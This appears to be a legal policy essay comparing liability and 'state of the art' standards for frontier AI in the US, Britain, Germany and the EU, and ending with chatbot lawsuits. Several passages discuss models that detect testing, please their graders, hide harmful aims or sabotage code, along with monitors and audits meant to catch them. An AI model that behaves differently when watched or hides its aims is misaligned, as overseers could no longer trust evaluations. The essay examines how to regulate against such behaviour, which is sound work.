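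Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so no court ever applied it. After repeated attempts at reform and a delay, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It repeals and rewrites that whole part of the state's code and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care for both developers and the businesses that use their systems. It also removes the presumption that went with that duty. Another law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, approved of the change, and its *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists reasonable care among the "vague standards" that the legislature removed.

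Colorado's new AI law replaces internal governance requirements with disclosure duties and consumer rights modelled on American credit-reporting law. But Goodwin expects businesses to keep using governance frameworks to "demonstrate reasonable care" (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Negligence law still applies after the statutory duty is repealed, so a company that expects lawsuits will want records of what it did.

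Texas kept a version of this approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, which also presumes reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. A company can escape liability for a violation that it finds through its own internal review, if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile of NIST's risk management framework or with another recognised framework. Following NIST is therefore not enough on its own. The protection also matters less than it first appears to, because most of the Act's prohibitions cover intentional wrongs, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves, and a company seldom does that through lack of care.

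NIST's framework is a sensible guide to finding, measuring and managing risks, but NIST deliberately did not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. A developer could follow every step, conclude that its model had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, record its decision to accept that chance, and still comply. If Congress presumed that frontier model developers who followed a framework like this had taken reasonable care, the government would have to prove that a careful developer would have done more. It would need an estimate of P to do so, and the presumption would protect the developer whenever no good estimate was available.

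State lawmakers addressing catastrophic risk have so far mentioned care without requiring it. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that collective safety will depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care", but nobody can sue over a finding.

### The Senate's unfinished duty of care

For a few days in September 2026, a federal duty of care looked close. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. The next day, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) gave the first details of the duty. Companies would have to design their products "with the goal" of preventing catastrophic risks. That wording could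 require very little, because a company can sincerely have a goal and still pursue it badly.

On 14 September Rozen described a stronger approach, in which the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not immediately determine what would qualify as "reasonable".

This design would reverse the usual order of a negligence case, in which the claimant proves carelessness after being hurt. The developer would have to demonstrate care on request, even if no accident had occurred. Under the AI LEAD Act, a separate U.S. Senate bill, the claimant would still have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the developer had failed to use reasonable care in designing its product. Both proposals refer to care, but if the evidence were inconclusive, the developer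 would probably fail under the first and win under the second.

Because "reasonable" was undefined, the commerce secretary would be the first to decide what it meant. There is some case for this, since the department employs AI safety researchers and could publish guidance that improved every year. But a secretary friendly to the industry could accept a slide presentation as proof of reasonable care. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts, but only over decisions to block a model, so it is unclear who could object if the secretary accepted too little evidence.

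Stan reported that the negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify models. Twenty organisations wanted more. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, to make independent audits mandatory, and not to override stronger state laws, as part of the draft would have done. Technology companies, they wrote, "cannot be allowed to set their own rules". Under a duty of care, an official or a judge could reject a developer's idea of what was reasonable, so companies would not quite be setting their own rules. But the developer would make the first judgement, and in most cases nobody would review it.

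President Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated and told them any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

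On 19 November, after the election, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that the next majority leader should have a plan for AI on the first day. He asked for a strong system of third-party evaluation, protection against cyber and biological threats, and "clear rules of the road" to hold companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. The letter does not mention a duty of care. The next day, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

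### Britain's stricter test

British safety law has a version of reasonable care that works better when P is unknown. Many of its duties require an employer to prevent harm "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the leading case on those words, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed on him. The Board argued that it could not reasonably be expected to support every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow.

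Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison. Asquith added that the owner must make this calculation before the accident.

Unlike Hand's test, this test requires a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it is expected to save, and it puts the burden of proof on the defendant. Parliament kept that burden on defendants in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, even in criminal trials.

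No statute says how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that for high risks to the public, costs might have to exceed benefits by a factor of ten. Applied to the $50 million safeguard and the $10 billion accident, that factor lowers the tipping point from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent:

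| Chance of the accident | Expected loss | Does the developer owe the safeguard under Hand's formula? | And under the British test, with a factor of ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | No | No |
| 0.1% | $10 million | No | Yes |
| 1% | $100 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |

Even with the multiplier, the experts' range of 0.01 to 10 percent includes the tipping point of 0.05 percent, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that wants to leave out the safeguard has to show that the chance is below 0.05 percent. If that range is its only evidence, it fails and must buy the safeguard. Under the usual American rule, a claimant with the same evidence would have to show that the chance was above 0.5 percent, and might well fail too.

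The British rule seems better for a safeguard that a rich company can afford. At worst, it makes the company spend $50 million on a danger that turns out to be tiny, whereas the American rule could leave the public with a $10 billion accident.

### Taking care without knowing

Reasonable care has an important advantage over certification, because a developer can exercise it without knowing whether its model is safe. Courts have long judged people who did not know of a danger. In 1947 two men were paralysed after minor operations in an English hospital, because disinfectant had seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. Nobody knew then that this could happen. Lord Denning wrote in *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954) that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent.

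The standard also rises with knowledge. A hospital that stored its ampoules in the same way after the danger became known would have been careless, even without new legislation. This is very useful for a technology that changes every few months, because a court can find a company careless for leaving an internet connection unchecked or neglecting a warning, even if no legislator thought to list that failure and the company left it out of its own published plan.

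AI developers are in a weaker position than the hospital because they know that their models may have defects that testing misses. They have published papers on evaluation awareness and on models that please their graders. A developer can take every known precaution and still have a model that nobody can show to be safe, and reasonable care may permit its release anyway.

Reasonable care could also require a developer to hold a model back, since that too is a precaution. In *Latimer v. AEC* (1953), a rainstorm left a factory floor slippery with oil, and the owners spread all the sawdust they had. The House of Lords decided that they did not have to close the factory to stop one man from slipping, but the judges accepted that a grave enough danger could require closure. In practice, courts rarely go that far. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*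 (1980) that courts in negligence cases usually examine how carefully someone carried out an activity, and pay much less attention to whether he should have done it at all.

Suppose that delaying a release for more safety work would cost $1 billion, and that the catastrophe it might prevent would kill a million people, a loss of about $10 trillion at the values American agencies use. Under Hand's formula, the developer should wait if the delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. No claimant could prove that it would, so under the American burden of proof the developer can release the model. Under the British test, with its factor of ten, the developer would have to prove that waiting would lower the probability by less than 1 in 100,000. It couldn't prove this either, so it would have to wait, and if the extra work did not improve the evidence, it might have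 to wait again. At this scale the British test starts to resemble a certification rule that nobody can satisfy.

So the objection is sound for the largest risks, at least where the claimant has the burden of proof. It is much weaker for the accidents that have happened so far, which involved mistakes that a careful company could have found and fixed. A legislature could apply a reasonable care standard to such accidents and still need a separate rule about when a developer must stop.

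### How careful was the invented developer?

Much of what the hypothetical developer did is evidence of care that a jury would view favorably. It published a plan and followed it, ran 30,000 tests, and gave an outside evaluator three weeks of access, longer than the ten working days METR spent testing Mythos 5.1. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, however, a court could still find that the usual amount of outside testing was too little.

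The developer's case is weakest on the safeguards that it knows fail against persistent users. A claimant would ask which repairs the developer had considered and rejected. Suppose that suspending accounts after repeated attempts would have cost $2 million, and that the misuse could cause a $10 billion loss. The Hand formula would require the repair if the probability of that loss were above 0.02 percent, and leaving it out would probably be a breach. If the developer had made every repair its engineers could think of, an attacker's success would be much weaker evidence of a breach.

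The model's remarks about being tested are a warning of possible sabotage, like the neighbours' warnings about the haystack. A careful developer would not be reassured by the clean test results. It might have a separate monitor check the code the model writes, keep the model away from critical systems and start with a small group of customers. It can take these precautions without finding out whether the model is hiding anything.

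If the developer took these precautions, an American court would probably find that it had taken reasonable care, and it could release the model. A British court would also want to see a calculation, made before release, showing that the cost of the next precaution on the developer's list was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The 30,000 clean tests would be a poor basis for that calculation, since the model may have detected that they were tests.

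## What does state of the art require?

Under a duty of reasonable care, a court must decide which precautions a careful developer would have taken. A law can narrow that task by requiring developers to use the state of the art, as the European Union has done for AI, and companies can also invoke the state of the art as a defence in lawsuits over defective products. However, laws that refer to the progress of technology can demand very different amounts of effort. German judges distinguished between these demands in a dispute about a nuclear reactor.

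### The Kalkar ladder

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a plutonium-fuelled fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for something so dangerous.

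Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), upheld the Act. In doing so, it described three ways for a law to refer to technology:

- **Generally recognised rules of technology.** An official or judge only has to find out what most practitioners accept. This is fairly easy, but accepted practice lags behind new technology.
- **The state of the art.** A method can count before most practitioners have accepted it or proved it in use. Officials and judges therefore have to take sides when engineers disagree.
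- **The state of science and technology.** The operator must take the precautions that the latest scientific knowledge calls for.

Schmitz (2022), in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, explains that the third level applies whether or not a precaution is technically feasible. The court concluded that the authorities must refuse the licence if nobody can build the necessary precaution yet. At the two lower levels, a company has to do only what is feasible.

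*Standardization and the state of the art*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and technical standards, instead describes the top level as what is "technically feasible at the present time". That would remove the main difference between the top two levels, and it contradicts the judgment, under which present feasibility does not limit the precautions required.

Cost also matters less at each step up, according to *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in a German gas and water industry magazine.

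| Level | What sets the bar | Does feasibility limit it? | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules | What most practitioners accept | Yes | Part of the balance |
| State of the art | The most effective methods available | Yes | Secondary in some areas |
| State of science and technology | What the latest science calls for | No | None when averting a danger |

Suppose most AI developers scan their models' code for sabotage with a simple filter, and two use a much better monitor that the others could also build. Suppose also that scientists agree only a reliable way to read a model's aims would catch the remaining cases, and nobody has one. The first level requires the filter, and the second requires the monitor. The third would stop the release because it requires the method for reading aims, which doesn't exist yet.

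The court accepted that all three terms are vague, but it thought rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety", since they would hold back better technology. Officials and judges must then supply the detail that parliament left out, and they also decide how much risk to accept. Even under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant without being absolutely certain that it would cause no future damage. But the probability of damage had to be as low as possible, and the graver the potential harm, the lower it had to be.

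At Kalkar, this discretion mattered more than the wording of the Act. Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the state government had turned against it and never issued the final permits.

Methods usually move to a lower standard as they age. Schmitz relays an account from TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, in which a measure starts as research, becomes the state of the art when it reaches the market, becomes a generally accepted rule as it spreads, and eventually loses recognition.

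An AI safety method can become less useful over time. For example, a monitor learns less from reading a model's written reasoning as models learn to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. If this method stopped working before anyone had a replacement, the state of the art in monitoring would get worse.

### The AI Act on the ladder

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, refers to the state of the art in its rules for two groups of products.

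Under the Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, grades exams or helps to run a power grid, must take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. This qualifier brings the duty closer to the lowest level of the ladder, because it excludes methods that only a few leading experts use. Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, which rules out the top level.

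The other group is general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for roughly what American laws call frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief from the European think tank Interface, counted about 33 models above the Act's threshold in July 2025. The accompanying code's drafters expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time.

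Article 55 gives providers of these models four main duties, summarised by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from attack. The evaluations must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

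This belongs on the middle level. The word "standardised" is awkward, however, because a test usually becomes standard only after many people have used it for some time, and by then it may no longer be adequate for a frontier model.

The German ruling does not bind EU courts, but Schmitz argues that the ladder also works for EU law because it does not depend on the technology in question. A Swiss government legal opinion, BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, sorted the many technology clauses in EU and Swiss law into the same three types.

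### Consolidated findings or the forefront?

Two EU documents define the phrase in ways that would lead developers to do different things.

One definition comes from a December 2022 draft of the European Commission's request for technical standards on high-risk AI, quoted in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023). The draft defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". This need not include research "still in an experimental stage".

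The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help providers comply with the EU AI Act, refers to the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology", which it treats as going beyond best practice. Providers cannot settle what counts as the forefront just by agreeing among themselves.

For example, Højmark and colleagues published a test in July 2026 for models that have learned to please their grader. Under the draft request, a developer could skip this test, because a few months of results from a handful of models are hardly a consolidated finding. But a developer following the Code would need a good reason to skip it, since the method is published and addresses a known weakness of ordinary alignment tests.

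For now the definitions apply to different products, but Article 55 lets providers of general-purpose models rely on the Code only until an official European standard for those models exists. If the committee writing it worked from consolidated findings, the standard could require less of developers than the Code does.

### How a standard becomes a checklist

Most companies never have to interpret "state of the art" themselves, because EU product law usually turns such phrases into technical standards:

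1. The law states a requirement in general terms, for example that the remaining risk must be acceptable.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to describe how a company can meet it.
3. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, write the standard.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

After the fourth step, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Regulators must assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers until somebody shows otherwise.

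This changes the burden of proof. The magazine article gives an example from German energy law, which presumes that a gas installation is technically sound if it follows the gas and water association's rules. An operator may use other methods but must then prove that experts generally accept those too. If an AI standard worked this way, a developer that had followed it would win whenever the evidence about its precautions was inconclusive.

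The presumption is only as reliable as the standard behind it. KAN notes that German courts do not treat standards as law and have held that standards can lag behind accepted good practice. The Commission's guide to product rules assumes that official European standards reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, and says that a standard should lose its presumption if it does not. But someone first has to notice that the standard is outdated, and in AI a standard could be out of date on the day it is published.

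So far, delay has been the bigger problem. The Commission formally asked for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committees missed that deadline, and no draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when one on quality management did. At that point, the committees aimed to finish the main standards around the end of 2026.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, partly because the standards were late. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as toys, from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay spares companies from guessing what the requirements mean, but leaves the public without the Act's protection for longer.

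The dates for general-purpose models did not change. Providers' duties began in August 2025, although those with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. No standard would have been ready in time, so the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the Code instead. Thirteen experts led the work, which took eleven months and involved more than 1,000 participants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral supported the Code, and Meta said it would not sign.

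Article 55 gives a presumption of conformity only to official standards, and lets signatories "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance. CSET therefore slightly overstates the Code's effect when it describes the Code as offering a presumption of conformity. The practical difference may be small as long as the Commission both approves the Code and enforces the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate.

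Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

EU investigations usually take much longer than four months, so a fine that tests the meaning of "state of the art" is unlikely to come soon. Until then, companies will learn what the office expects mainly from its questions about their reports. In 2025, Soder and Prović doubted whether the office could build enough technical expertise to use its powers well.

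### Is the phrase circular?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino complain that the draft request's definition is vague "to the point of being circular". The definition leaves unclear whether standards must match the state of the art or determine it. A company could follow a standard because it reflects the state of the art, while the standards committee had identified the state of the art by looking at what companies do.

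They describe a similar case with medical devices. European law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a precaution, and the European version later ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they did not know when a manufacturer could stop adding precautions, because another is always possible. One consultancy advised clients who wanted to consider costs to record those costs in a separate document.

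Manufacturers now prove that they have reduced risks as far as possible by showing that they used state-of-the-art measures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that "state of the art" effectively means something close to current good practice in the industry. A rule that sounded stricter than reasonable care therefore came to depend largely on what manufacturers already did. Judge Hand refused to treat that kind of evidence as conclusive in *The T.J. Hooper*.

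One solution is to have a public body check how an industry defines the state of the art. In Germany, operators of critical infrastructure can write down the state of the art in IT security for their sector, and the federal information security office, the BSI, decides whether the document is suitable. Schmitz still sees a problem, because industry associations want approval for what they already consider best practice, and outsiders cannot always tell which criteria the associations used.

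Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, propose a more open process for AI. Their memo, which the think tank The Future Society published with Oxford researchers in spring 2026, says that a company, an academic or a campaign group should be able to advance the state of the art. The claim would need support from outside the company, for example through peer review or because another team had reproduced the result. A measure would then have to meet three criteria:

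- **Availability:** providers can actually adopt it, so it is more than an aspiration.
- **Proportionality:** it strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden. If a risk is high or uncertain, providers may have to accept greater costs.
- **Verifiability:** people outside the company can examine the method and reproduce any test results.

The AI Office would look for gaps in current practice, collect evidence about new measures and decide which qualify, with help from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It would list the results in a register open to outsiders, but restrict access to sensitive details.

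Højmark and colleagues' test would probably meet the first criterion, since a developer can run it on its own model. It should also be proportionate, because the work is minor compared with training a frontier model. Verifiability is harder to establish because, although the method is public, an outside team can repeat the test on a company's model only if the company lets it fine-tune that model.

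This proposal largely answers the charge of circularity, because the companies' habits would no longer determine what counts as state of the art. But the proposal would still depend on experts agreeing, and Baig and colleagues' results suggest that they often won't.

Developers could train their models to pass a listed test, so the register should describe kinds of evidence and keep the test questions in its restricted part.

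The availability criterion keeps the proposal on the middle level of the Kalkar ladder. It does not require a provider to show whether a model has a hidden aim if no available method can do so.

### The separate demand for acceptable risk

A company can reduce a risk as far as anyone knows how and still be left with too much of it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make this point about high-risk systems, and the Code deals with it by adding a second demand. A provider has to use state-of-the-art methods, and it also has to determine that the remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. Going by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) and CSET's account, this works as follows:

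1. The provider writes a framework that defines measurable levels of risk, called tiers, and explains which ones it will accept. At least one tier must be higher than any its models have reached.
2. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a description.
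4. It compares the estimates with its tiers and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that appear after testing, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that somebody gets around.
5. If any risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or withdraws it, and then assesses the risk again.
6. It justifies its conclusion in a report to the AI Office.

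A safety margin is easy to apply when a test has a good scale. Suppose a provider decides that it will not release a model without stronger safeguards if the model can complete 60 percent of a set of expert virology tasks. If better prompting and tools have raised earlier models' scores by as much as 15 percentage points after release, the provider should add the safeguards once a model reaches 45 percent.

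This doesn't work when a test is saturated, as Anthropic's best tests of automated AI research were. For loss of control, there isn't even an agreed scale, and nobody knows how many points of margin would account for a model recognizing that it is being tested.

The provider also chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET replies that the provider has to choose in advance, so it cannot relax its limits when a profitable model turns out to exceed them. This is better than deciding after the results are in, but the restraint is weaker than it sounds because the provider can revise its framework. If it does, it must record its reasons and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

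The AI Office will also struggle to compare companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found that developers' approaches to risk varied so much that it was hard to tell how much risk each one contributed or whose methods worked better. It convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to start developing standard tiers. If every provider used the same tiers, the office could at least see which company was accepting the most risk.

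Even so, the Code requires much more than SB 53, which lets a developer just describe its approach. The Code's signatories need measurable limits, a safety margin and a rule against going ahead if the risk is unacceptable. But the public sees less under the Code, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only in limited circumstances. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summarise their risk assessments.

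Under the Code, the provider has to justify going ahead with a model, so inconclusive evidence favours caution. A dispute over a fine might turn out differently, because the Commission would presumably have to show that the provider had broken its duties. A provider with a careful report could argue that reasonable experts might share its judgement.

### Using the best methods and learning little

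In October 1707 a British fleet returning from the Mediterranean struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly. Four ships sank and well over a thousand sailors died. The navigators had misjudged their position, partly because even the best methods available at the time could not reliably measure longitude at sea.

An AI developer may also meet the state of the art without having enough evidence to rule out serious risks. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most thorough any company has produced, and there is a good case that its methods are the state of the art. METR's reviewers still thought it fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Both judgements can be correct, because the first compares the report with what other developers can do and the second with what somebody would need to know to rule out misalignment.

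*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by researchers from Oxford, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, surveys the field's unsolved problems. These problems are also part of the forefront of research, so a developer that keeps up with the research will know how little some of its own tests can show.

A rough calculation shows how much a better method can help. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a harmful hidden aim. She runs an audit that would find such an aim 58 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance that the model has the aim and the audit missed it is 0.10 × 0.42, or 4.2 percent. The chance that there was nothing to find is 90 percent. Her new estimate is:

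0.042 ÷ (0.042 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5 percent

The 58 percent is the success rate of the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5 percent of the time, which would have left her estimate at about 6.7 percent. If these rates carried over to real hidden aims, a law that required the better tool would lower her estimate from about 6.7 to 4.5 percent. That reduction is worthwhile, but most people would not call a 4.5 percent chance of a harmful hidden aim safe.

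The standard has much more effect on developers who are well behind the leaders. CSET cites a report that found that fewer than half of the companies it reviewed described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Companies that did no such testing would have to start. The AI Office can also prove that a developer skipped a test or lacked a monitor.

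It is less clear whether the standard pushes the leaders to improve. Schmitz notes that it can encourage innovation, because companies have to keep adapting to it. But a company that invents a better and more expensive safety test also raises the standard it must meet, so it may prefer not to look for one. Letting academics and other outsiders advance the state of the art reduces this problem, if they have enough access to frontier models. Britain tried paying for progress in 1714, seven years after the wreck, when Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea.

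Lawmakers could instead move AI to the top level of the Kalkar ladder and require whatever precautions scientists consider necessary, even if nobody can build them yet. If scientists agreed that a frontier model needs a reliable check for hidden aims, no company could get a licence until somebody had invented one. Officials would find it hard to defend treating hidden aims as a residual risk of the kind the German court let them accept. Developers know about this danger and cannot reliably check for it, so it is more than a remote possibility left over after they have dealt with everything else.

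A more modest reform would require developers to measure how well their methods work. A developer could plant hidden aims in some copies of its model, then report how many its auditors find and how often they raise a false alarm about an unaltered copy. The AI Office could then judge how strong the evidence from a clean audit is, which it cannot do from a statement that the developer used the best tools available.

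### The invented developer in Europe

Suppose the invented developer sells its model in Europe and has signed the Code. Its work would probably meet the older definition of state of the art, which is based on consolidated findings. It ran 30,000 simulated tasks, and both simulated tasks and outside evaluation are well-established methods.

Under the Code's definition, the developer has probably not done enough to follow up its model's remarks about being tested. It could check how the model's behaviour changes when the test environment looks more realistic, use Højmark and colleagues' method to see whether the model is trying to please its grader, and audit copies of the model with planted aims. If three weeks were too short for the outside evaluator to study these questions seriously, the developer should have allowed more time.

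The developer does not fall below the state of the art merely because its safeguards fail against persistent users, since other developers' safeguards have the same weakness. It would fall below if it had not adopted a more effective safeguard that was available at a proportionate cost.

The developer still has to decide whether the risk of losing control of the model is acceptable, and it can't base that decision on clean test results alone. It could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that a monitor and tight limits on the model's access would contain any sabotage. A careful report along these lines might satisfy the AI Office. If the office disagreed, it would have to say how much risk is too much, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure.

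## What happens when the question is left to a court?

If neither a statute nor a regulator sets a limit on risk, a judge or jury may have to decide whether a developer did enough, usually after someone gets hurt. Americans could sue AI companies for negligence and defective products before any state passed an AI safety law, and many have sued. By December 2026, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

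A claim has to pass several stages before a claimant wins damages. Uncertainty about how AI models behave helps claimants at some stages and developers at others.

### Will the judge hear the case?

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss. To decide, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Nobody has to prove anything about how a model works at this stage, so unsettled science is only a small obstacle for the claimant.

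The best-known ruling of this kind on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed several others, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also declined to hold at that early stage that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech.

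Lawyers disagree about whether Conway decided that a chatbot is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the ruling confirms that courts are extending design-focused product liability to AI systems. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question is still open. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. Because she was ruling only on the complaint, she could have revisited the point later.

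A California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, took a different view of social media in 2023, when she dismissed product liability claims against several platforms but let a negligence claim proceed, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). OpenAI now argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service.

### Why "product or service" matters

The answer could decide who carries the burden of proof. A claimant normally has to prove negligence against a service provider. But the seller of a defective product is strictly liable, so it must pay for the harm even if it was careful.

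The families suing OpenAI mostly complain about its design choices. A design defect makes every copy of a product too dangerous, unlike a manufacturing fault in a single item. The court still has to decide how much danger is too much, and many states require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. That is close to naming the precaution a careful company would have taken, so strict liability for designs is often similar to liability for negligence.

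California law is more favorable to claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an industrial loader, the state's Supreme Court held that a claimant need only show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Inconclusive evidence about ChatGPT's risks would therefore count against OpenAI if this rule applied, but against the families if ChatGPT is a service.

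Manufacturers can often reply that nobody knew how to build anything safer at the time. In 1973 Samuel Bailey fell out of a fishing boat in Texas when it hit a tree stump, and the boat circled back and killed him. His family said the boat should have had a switch to stop the motor when the driver fell out. The seller answered that no such switch had been available for that kind of boat. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980) the Texas Supreme Court held that the jury could hear this answer, because it had to judge the design by what was feasible at the time of sale. Some states treat this state-of-the-art argument as a complete defence, and others as evidence for the jury to weigh.

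The defence protects AI developers best against the claim that they should have trained a different model. Nobody can yet train a frontier model that reliably has no hidden aims, so a claimant cannot point to one as an alternative. A claimant does better to challenge the system around the model. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, did this when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the technology to block those conversations did not exist.

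### Getting the documents

If the court does not dismiss the complaint, each side can demand relevant records from the other. This stage, called discovery, helps claimants most, because an AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its model. A claimant can ask for test results, internal warnings and messages in which managers argued about a release date.

Judges have been willing to order a lot of disclosure. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright dispute with *The New York Times* and other publishers. Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) suggested that this litigation might become the first significant test of when companies must disclose AI system logs. Companies can ask the judge to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, or object that a request would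 cost too much for what it would reveal.

However, discovery only produces evidence that already exists. A developer that never tested for a failure has no bad result to disclose, and the claimant still carries the burden of proof. She can argue that a careful company would have run the test, but she can't show what it would have found unless her own expert runs it. The expert needs the version of the model that caused the harm, and developers regularly replace their models. Asking the court early on to order the developer to keep a copy may therefore help her more than any document she obtains.

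### Which experts may speak?

Jurors need experts to explain an AI model, and the judge decides which experts they hear. In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's method is reliable. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and how widely the field accepts it. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets this standard. California's state courts, which are hearing most of the ChatGPT cases, use their own test of whether an expert's reasoning supports the opinion.

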